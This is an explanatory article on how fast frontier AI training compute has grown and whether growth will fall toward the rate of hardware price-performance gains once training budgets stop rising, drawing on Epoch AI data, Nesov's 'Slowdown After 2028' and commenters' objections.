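# Frontier AI training compute growth after spending stops rising

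## Training compute, budgets and price-performance

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown by a factor of four to five a year, mostly because developers have spent more each year on chips. Spending can't keep rising this quickly forever. One forecast is that when the largest training budgets stop rising in real terms (a spending plateau), growth in training compute will fall toward the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 a year. This remaining growth is called the residual rate.

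### Operations, chips and dollars

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the training data, which takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public figures on this subject, estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

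A frontier model is one of the few trained with the most compute at the time of its release. In practice, analysts count the top five or ten. This definition depends only on compute, and a model trained with less compute can still perform better. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but GPT-5 was better at coding and search. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even as the largest runs grew much faster.

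A frontier model's training system is the set of chips, networking and buildings it trains on. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares peak speeds, and real workloads can run much slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

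Companies pay for such facilities with capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips and data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center needs about $38 billion of capex up front. Capex is far larger than the cost of any one training run because the chips are used for other work afterward. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only the cost of each run's electricity and the value its chips lost during the run, assuming that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. On that basis, GPT-4 cost about $40 million. The hardware it was trained on cost about $800 million to buy, and either figure can fairly be given as the cost of GPT-4.

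### The growth identity

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = chip spending × price-performance × utilization × training time

Price-performance is the peak computing speed, in FLOP/s, that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Chip spending times price-performance gives the whole system's peak speed. Multiplying that speed by utilization, the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, and by training time in seconds gives training compute in FLOP.

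As an illustration, take a billion dollars' worth of H100s at the chip's release price, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives as $34,000. That buys about 29,000 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Running for 100 days at 35% of peak, they perform close to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the compute of GPT-4. (Servers and networking would roughly double the bill, by the overheads that Cottier and colleagues use.)

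Because the four factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If spending doubles and price-performance rises 1.4x while the other two factors stay fixed, compute grows 2.8x. The logarithm of compute growth is the sum of the logarithms of the four growth factors, which lets us calculate each factor's share of the growth.

If training compute grows 4x a year and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, near the middle of the published estimates, spending has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.86x a year. This assumes that utilization and training time stay constant. In base-10 logarithms, the growth in compute is 0.602, of which 0.456 comes from spending and 0.146 from price-performance, so spending accounts for 76% of the growth and better hardware for 24%. If spending stops rising, compute grows only 1.4x a year. Over four years, it would increase 3.8x instead of 256x.

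The identity as written uses the purchase price of the chips. A developer that rents chips pays by the chip-hour, so its cost already includes training time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate rental cost by dividing a model's FLOP by the FLOP one chip delivers in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Comparisons of growth in "training cost" with growth in "chip spending" need to distinguish between purchase and rental costs, or they count the lengthening of training runs twice.

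Epoch AI has measured a related split for frontier models since 2018. Training compute grew about 4.2x a year. Each year, chips got 1.41x faster, developers used 1.69x more of them, and training runs lasted 1.53x longer (a separate Epoch AI estimate of growth in run length, for language models since 2020, is 1.4x a year). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for roughly 27% of the growth, more chips for 40% and longer runs for 33%. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6x because different models are missing different data. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Better utilization may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had data on it.

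This split differs from the one between spending and price-performance, because a faster chip usually costs more. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 did in 2016, while performing seventeen times as much computation per dollar. So some of the 1.41x gain in chip speed should be attributed to higher spending.

### How fast compute and cost have grown

Epoch AI's current headline figure, updated on November 5, 2026, is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The regression behind that figure gives 4.7x, with a 90% range of 4.3x to 5.2x. For the wider class of notable models, which also includes smaller systems that were highly cited, historically important or widely used, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4x a year since 2010.

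Whether a source says 4x or 5x depends mostly on which models it includes and where it starts the clock. An analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to May 2024, shows how much the answer moves:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
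| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Early deep-learning experiments may have expanded quickly because they were small relative to the available hardware, then slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 to 3.3x, a change about as large as the gap between "4x" and "5x".

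A cruder check is to extrapolate from GPT-3. At 4x a year, the largest model of December 2023 would have used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5x a year, 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had just over five years earlier, which is growth of about 4.2x a year. Grok 4 is still the largest run with a public estimate, and information on closed models has been sparse since early 2025, so the most recent part of the 5x trend is less well supported than the rest. Over five years, growth of 5x a year leads to about three times as much compute as growth of 4x a year.

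The standard historical estimate of growth in training costs comes from Cottier and colleagues, who studied 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023. They estimate that the cost of the final training run, measured as lost chip value plus energy, grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using cloud rental prices or hardware purchase prices instead gives 2.5x a year. At 2.4x a year, the most expensive run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027.

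The 2.4x annual growth in costs looks a little low beside the fourfold growth in compute. The study assumes that price-performance improves about 1.38x a year, and 2.4 × 1.38 is only 3.3. Part of the gap probably comes from Google's in-house chips, whose costs the study had to estimate because Google didn't sell them. Excluding these chips raises cost growth to about 2.9x and the product to 4.0. The 1.38x figure also leaves out gains from less precise number formats. The newer figures fit together better. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. These multiply to 5.2x, although the periods behind the numbers don't match exactly.

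Growth factors are easier to compare when converted into times. A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year doubles every log 2 ÷ log *g* years and grows tenfold every 1 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 months | 8.8 |
| 1.4x | 25 months | 6.8 |
| 1.5x | 21 months | 5.7 |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 2.5 |
| 4x | 6 months | 1.7 |
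| 5x | 5 months | 1.4 |

A tenfold increase in training compute takes about a year and a half at recent rates, but would take six to nine years at the residual rate. The 2.5x row shows the recent yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

### Which compute the forecast is about

"Compute" can mean the computation used for one model's final training run, for all of a lab's research, or for everything a lab does, including serving customers. It can also mean the capacity of all the AI chips in the world. These amounts differ greatly and have been growing at different rates.

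In all the trends above, "training compute" means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. This is a small part of research compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about 10% of that went into the final runs of released models, Denain and Wu estimate. The shares at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. The $5 billion figure is uncertain, since Epoch AI built it from press reports and had to assume that OpenAI spreads some research costs over two years. Even so, the estimate suggests far more experimentation than Cottier and colleagues allowed for in 2024, when they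 took total development compute to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

Spending on research compute can grow even when final training runs shrink. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

A lab's total compute also includes inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, split about evenly between research and inference. At 35% utilization, a fleet of that size could repeat Grok 4's entire training in about ten days. News about compute spending usually refers to this total. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing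 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, but these figures include the cost of serving a fast-growing number of customers, so they don't show how large the next training run will be.

Chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating capacity.

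The forecast of a slowdown is about final training runs at the frontier. A developer's research compute limits the size of its training runs, and the world's total compute limits what any developer can use. Compute at either level can grow faster than the total it draws on by taking a larger share of it. For example, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. This faster growth can continue only until the share reaches 100%.

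## The argument that growth will fall to the hardware rate

The case for a slowdown has four premises:

1. Frontier training compute has grown mostly because developers have spent more on each training system.
2. Training budgets can't keep rising at this pace for more than a few years, unless AI begins to earn far more money than it does now.
3. Everything else that adds to growth, apart from better hardware, is small or temporary.
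4. Hardware keeps getting cheaper at about its historical rate, even after budgets stop rising.

If all four are true, growth in training compute eventually falls to the residual rate, about 1.4x a year.

Premise 2 does not fully support this conclusion, because it only rules out budgets that keep more than doubling every year. Budgets could still grow 20% a year, and compute would then grow 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7x a year. Growth falls to 1.4x only if the largest budgets stop rising. Premise 4 is easy to overlook because price-performance has improved for so long, but it improved while chip sales were growing, and a spending plateau would end that growth.

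### The calculation, step by step

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quantifies the argument. It compares the peak speed of the largest training systems in 16-bit arithmetic at two-year intervals. The figures for 2026 were a forecast based on the plans for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas.

| Year | Chips | Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Peak speed of system (FLOP/s) | Cost of system | Training compute (FLOP) |
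|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The A100 and Blackwell are the Nvidia chip generations before and after the H100. For the 2024 and 2026 systems, the last column assumes a 3.5-month run at 40% of peak speed.

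Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system rises by a factor that Nesov rounds to 160, or about 3.55x a year. Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year for training compute also includes the lengthening of training runs, which Nesov holds fixed. Run length grows 1.4x a year, and 3.55 times 1.4 is 5.0.

Nesov then separates growth in spending from improvement in hardware. At the middle of the 2024 cost range, a buyer paid about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, including networking and other overheads. For 2026, Nesov assumes $4 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, or about $55,000 per chip. Each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $22,000. The price of computing speed therefore halves in two years, which means price-performance improves 1.42x a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate at the time of 1.39x. Total system cost rises from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion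 over the same two years, which is 5.5x, or 2.35x a year.

These two rates multiply to 3.3x, not 3.55x, because the cost figures cover only 2024 to 2026. Speed grew 11x in those two years, after growing 14x in the two years before. On this split, spending accounts for about 71% of the growth in speed, which supports premise 1, but the percentage is based on only two systems.

Nesov then extends the cost trend. Another 5.5-fold increase would bring the cost of the largest system to about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers "borderline plausible". One more would bring it to $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov doubts that anyone would pay that much unless AI had become far more capable by then. So in this scenario budgets stop rising at about $140 billion. The 2028 system would run at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, about 2,000 times as fast as the system that trained GPT-4, and could train a model with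 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

After 2028, growth comes only from price-performance. Dividing the logarithms of the old and new annual growth factors gives ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4 = 1.267 ÷ 0.336, or about 3.8 (Nesov gives 3.7), so any given multiple of compute would take about 3.8 times as long to reach as it does now. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years, until around 2050.

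This date depends heavily on the residual rate. The second 2,000-fold increase would take 29 years if price-performance improved 1.3x a year, and 19 years if it improved 1.5x a year.

### What companies had built by late 2026

Nesov's 2026 system was still mostly under construction when the post appeared. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents by November 1, 2026, compared with the 1.1 million that Nesov's figures imply. The last quarter of this capacity is less certain. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the other two are now running.

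The Abilene site cost an estimated $31.2 billion, more than the $22 to $28 billion in the calculation. Much of the difference may come from what each figure includes. In a later reply to a commenter, Nesov treats the $140 billion for 2028 as computing hardware alone and adds $60 billion for other infrastructure. Adding the same proportion to the calculation's figure for Abilene would give $31 to $40 billion.

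Other companies built on a similar scale. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is larger than Abilene, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach about a million H100-equivalents in October 2026. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, or 3.3x a year. Nesov's systems grow at the same rate between 2024 and 2026.

So the calculation was about right on the size of the systems. It is less clear whether anyone has used a whole system for one training run. A system of Abilene's size could perform roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 3.5 months, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, still the largest run with a public estimate. OpenAI also needs much of its computing power to serve customers.

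The 2028 figure looks too high. 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s is equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s at that site at the end of 2028. That is five times the size of Abilene, while staying on trend would require about fourteen times. Companies may still announce larger sites, and a developer could link several sites for one run. But in the comments, Nesov estimated that a system on trend would need 5 gigawatts of power, and thought 2 gigawatts was more likely in 2028, with 5 gigawatts arriving between 2029 and 2031. If so, growth would start to slow before budgets reached their ceiling.

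### The 1.55x compromise

The 2050 date assumes that the largest budgets stay flat for 22 years. A commenter on the post, romeo, thought the resulting slowdown was too severe. Starting from the supply of chips instead of the money to buy them, romeo guessed that production would grow 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. The commenter suggested that Nesov's assumption that investment would not grow might explain the difference.

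To estimate a realistic growth rate, Nesov compared investment during the dot-com boom with investment 25 years later. Around 2000, the largest projects cost $10 to $14 billion, or $19 to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centers) could afford about $80 billion of capex a year, three to four times as much. Nesov assumed that the leading AI companies of 2050 would likewise be able to spend three times the $140 billion of 2028 each year, and that two years of capex could go into one training system. The 2050 system would then cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 system.

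A sixfold increase over 22 years is growth of a little under 1.1x a year. It also saves time. At 1.4x a year, hardware improvements alone would need about five years to deliver six times as much compute, so the second 2,000-fold increase would finish around 2045 instead of 2050. romeo pointed out that the two approaches now agreed:

- 1.3x (chip production) × 1.2x (chip efficiency) ≈ 1.55x
- 1.1x (investment) × 1.4x (price-performance) ≈ 1.55x

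Growth of 1.55x a year would still be about a third of the recent pace on a logarithmic scale.

I wouldn't read much into the agreement itself, since Nesov had already seen romeo's figure, and romeo thought that 1.2x for both production and efficiency was also quite possible, which would give 1.44x. Half of Nesov's sixfold increase comes from letting one system absorb two years of capex, an assumption that has nothing to do with the dot-com comparison. The more useful lesson is how much a little growth in budgets matters. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, the identity from the previous section gives:

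| Yearly growth in budgets | Yearly growth in compute | Years to grow another 2,000x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.40x | 23 |
| 1.1x | 1.54x | 18 |
| 1.2x | 1.68x | 15 |
| 1.5x | 2.10x | 10 |
| 2.35x | 3.29x | 6 |

The 1.1x figure is a long-run average. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s that bankrupts many AI companies, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

### Which premise each objection disputes

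Premise 1 is about the past, and the main objections concern the other three.

Several people have pointed to sources of growth that premise 3 might underrate. Chip designers could accept lower profit margins, so the same budget would buy more chips. Developers could train for longer than 3.5 months, and Nesov expects them to do so once new systems arrive more slowly. They could also take a larger share of the world's chips. These are all one-time gains, and the last could run out quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to about 80% within five years if growth continues at 2025's rates.

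Cheaper chips wouldn't keep the budget trend going either. One commenter suggested that companies could avoid a $770 billion bill by designing their own chips. Nesov replied that the limit is on total spending. A developer with cheaper chips would buy more of them for the same $140 billion, so some growth would come sooner, leaving less for the 2030s and 2040s.

Benjamin_Todd, another commenter, disputes premise 4. Better chips require research budgets that keep growing, and chip companies pay for research out of sales. If spending on AI chips stops rising, research spending probably stops rising too, and efficiency gains could fall to nearly zero. Growth in training compute would then drop well below 1.4x a year. Todd acknowledges that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough research to prevent this.

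Nesov agrees that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled, and treats 1.4x as a starting point to adjust. New chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so research funded by the current boom might still improve chips in the 2030s. This seems to me a reason to expect Todd's effect to be delayed, but it doesn't answer the objection for a two-decade plateau.

Another challenge is that money may not be the limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that compute growth will slow by about 2029 because of limits on either investment or chip manufacturing capacity. Nesov has since moved toward the second explanation. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) puts the end of the current exponential growth at 2028 or later and a stronger slowdown at 2032 or later, and attributes both mainly to physical limits such as the supply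 of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. If that's right, premise 2 still holds, but for a different reason, and the rate after the slowdown depends on how fast chip production can expand.

### If AI earns enough to pay for larger systems

In premise 2, Nesov predicts a plateau only if AI has not become a "transformative commercial success" by about 2029, and the whole forecast depends on this condition. Nesov didn't particularly expect this outcome but couldn't rule it out.

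In the post's comments, Nesov uses today's technology giants to estimate that a company can earn around $100 billion a year from a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world. An AI company with that revenue could plausibly afford a $200 billion project every two years, including buildings and power. If AI could do a large part of human work, its market would be the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, and a $770 billion system would no longer look absurd.

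Revenue has grown quickly since then. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. A single company was thus approaching almost half of Nesov's $100 billion three years before the date in the forecast. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

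But revenue on this scale mostly delays the plateau. When costs rise 2.35x a year, a developer that can afford ten times as much reaches its new limit only 2.7 years later. Epoch AI sees a similar limit across the industry. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, 4x annual growth in training compute would require total AI capex to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

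## How fast hardware gets cheaper

If money limits training, the residual rate is the rate at which price-performance improves. Most published estimates of price-performance growth fall between 1.3x and 1.5x a year. After ten years, a fixed budget would buy 14 times as much compute at the low end of this range and 58 times at the high end. If electricity is the limit, operations per watt matter more.

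### The main estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use) released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or 1.33x a year. The 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used improved faster, at 1.40x a year. Epoch AI attributed part of this difference to researchers choosing better chips over time, and considered the figure for all GPUs more reliable. The best-value GPU on the market each month improved only 1.26x a year.

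*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-center GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per dollar grew 1.41x a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.31x in 32-bit. Launch prices rose 15% a year, but 16-bit speed rose 62% a year.

The newest and highest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combined sales and price data for 24 AI chips to calculate how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year, with a 90% range of 1.36x to 1.66x.

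| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier work | All GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 1.33x |
| Epoch AI, earlier work | GPUs common in AI research, 32-bit | 1.40x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 1.41x |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Whole training systems, 2024–2026, 16-bit | 1.42x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 analysis | AI chips sold, 2023–2025, adjusted for number format | 1.49x |

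The 1.49x figure covers only twelve quarters. Price-performance grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend line fitted through that flat stretch and jump is steeper than the overall gain, which was about 2.5x over the 2.75 years from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, or 1.40x a year. So the recent data don't clearly show that hardware is getting cheaper faster than before.

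### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar answer. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar using unrounded figures.

Over nine years, the yearly rates are:

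- performance: 200^(1/9) ≈ 1.80x
- price: 5.5^(1/9) ≈ 1.21x
- performance per dollar: 37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49x

A developer that keeps buying the same number of chips therefore needs a growing budget. Replacing each P100 with a GB300 would have multiplied the cost by 5.5. With a flat budget, the developer would have fewer than a fifth as many chips, each 200 times as fast.

### Why the estimates differ

Halving the number of bits used to represent each number usually doubles a chip's speed. Some estimates avoid this complication by using one number format for every chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses 32-bit speeds, although developers usually train models with shorter numbers. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

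Even after this adjustment, Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, looks about 55% better when measured at 4 bits than at 8. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it is about 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, where a factor of two would be normal. The 200x figure probably uses the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gain per dollar since the P100 would be nearer 24x, or 1.42x a year.

**Inflation.** Adjusting for inflation raises the estimated rate, because older chips' prices are higher in today's dollars. Epoch AI's 1.49x would be 1.45x without the adjustment. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted prices, and adjusting for inflation of 2% to 3% a year would raise their 1.41x to about 1.44x. The forecast is for budgets that stay flat in real terms, so the adjusted rate applies.

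Del Sozzo and colleagues count each chip model once, at its launch price. The 2026 Epoch AI analysis gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent the most. This better reflects what the industry paid, but the average can change without an improvement in technology. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. By my calculation from Epoch AI's sales table, this lowered the average by about 8%. The average rose again as H20 sales disappeared from the table by the end of 2025, but frontier developers in the United States had little reason to buy H20s anyway.

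The average also mixes two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but an outside customer wouldn't get the chip at that price.

An H100 cost $26,000 to $30,000, but a working training system also needs servers, networking, buildings and cooling. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the cost of a system of 100,000 H100s at roughly $49,000 per chip, with $33,800 for the servers, about $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for everything else. An estimate based only on chip prices therefore leaves out about 40% of the cost.

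Nesov's estimate of 1.42x a year compares whole H100 systems with systems built on the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's chip prices imply a gain of about 1.9x between the same two chips, or 1.38x a year over two years, so the other system costs seem to have fallen about as fast as chip costs. One reason may be that a system with fewer, faster chips needs less equipment to connect them. But Nesov's figure has a wide margin of error. The H100 system cost between $4 billion and $5 billion, and this range alone allows values from 1.35x to 1.51x a year.

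All of these estimates use peak speed, which matters less when a chip has to wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar only 8%, where bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between memory and chip. For work that depends heavily on memory, the useful gain per dollar could be well below 1.4x.

### Which improvements can continue

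One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* says that chip speed per square millimeter has grown about 1.35x a year, with the number format held constant. The commenter attributes about 1.25x a year to fitting more transistors into the same area and about 1.1x to better chip design.

The commenter expects transistor density to keep improving until 2045, but by only 1.1x to 1.2x a year. Together with design improvements, this would increase speed per square millimeter by about 1.25x a year. Cheaper manufacturing might add another 1.05x, for a total of 1.31x a year. The commenter still forecasts about 1.4x because Nvidia's profit margins could also fall, though this would be a one-time gain.

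Nesov doubts that the manufacturing cost per square millimeter will fall, because the silicon wafers that chips are cut from are becoming more complicated to produce. If it doesn't, that leaves 1.25x from the chips. Other parts of a data center might keep getting cheaper, though, and Nesov doesn't think anyone can predict the trend decades ahead by adding up its components.

Chips have gained speed by using shorter number formats, but those gains are nearly exhausted. Nvidia's data-center chips went from 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 to 4-bit in 2024. If each halving of length doubles speed, that was a 4x gain, or about 1.19x a year. Only two more halvings would leave a single bit, and models need some precision to train at all. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains will continue.

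Some design improvements were also one-time gains. In 2016 and 2017, Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI training. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes made the top chips about ten times as fast at 16-bit work. A tenfold gain spread over the 18 years of their data equals 1.14x a year, so without it the 1.41x trend would have been very roughly 1.24x. Designers may find another improvement of this size, but a forecast of 1.4x depends on them continuing to find such improvements.

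### If chip research depends on chip sales

Benjamin_Todd objected that a spending plateau would also flatten chip companies' research budgets. That would slow progress, because improvements tend to get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of price-performance takes twice as much research as the one before. If research spending grows 1.4x a year, price-performance doubles about every two years. If spending then levels off at its peak, the next doubling takes about three years (not four, because spending was below the peak during the previous doubling) and the one after that about six. The yearly gain in price-performance falls from 1.4x to about 1.3x, then to about 1.1x. The research needed for each doubling may rise more slowly than this, but any increase would eventually slow progress under a fixed budget.

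A plateau at a high level of spending would help hardware progress for a while. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Even if its sales stopped growing, the company could afford far more research than it could a few years ago. In the example above, though, permanently doubling the research budget brings progress forward by only about one doubling.

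Nesov's main reply is that the long-term trend has continued through many changes in its causes. It has always been hard to say what would keep Moore's law going (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), yet improvement continued. Nesov thinks growth in transistors per chip has mostly stopped, while price-performance has kept improving, perhaps now because of better ways of packaging several chips together. This history is a good reason not to predict a sudden halt, but it is weaker evidence about a long plateau in spending, because chip sales usually grew during those decades.

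The current boom is a partial test of how closely hardware progress follows spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Price-performance improved 1.4x to 1.5x a year, hardly faster than before. Either spending has little effect on the rate of improvement, or the extra research it funds hasn't reached the market yet.

These explanations lead to different forecasts, and a few years of data from one boom aren't enough to show which is right. If spending has little effect, the 1.4x rate could continue through a spending plateau. If the results are delayed, hardware could improve unusually quickly for some years and then slow down. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects faster gains before 2030, partly because they expect the new research to start producing results. Nesov, who raised the possibility of a delay,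 adds that if higher spending hasn't visibly sped up progress so far, it might not do so later either.

### Higher prices in 2026

The price-performance estimates above mostly use prices from 2025 or earlier. Parts of the supply chain have since become more expensive. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, warned that input costs were rising and said Nvidia was trying to keep its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after production costs, in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). To keep it at 75%, Nvidia would have to charge four dollars more for every extra dollar of cost.

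A year later, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). By August 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $160 billion of memory, one of the inputs in demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

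Rental prices rose too. The cloud company Nebius announced its second increase in three months, as KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported in September. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the new hourly prices:

| Chip | Before October 1 | From October 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
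| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Nebius also raised the price of rented server memory by about 41% and of ordinary processors by 25%.

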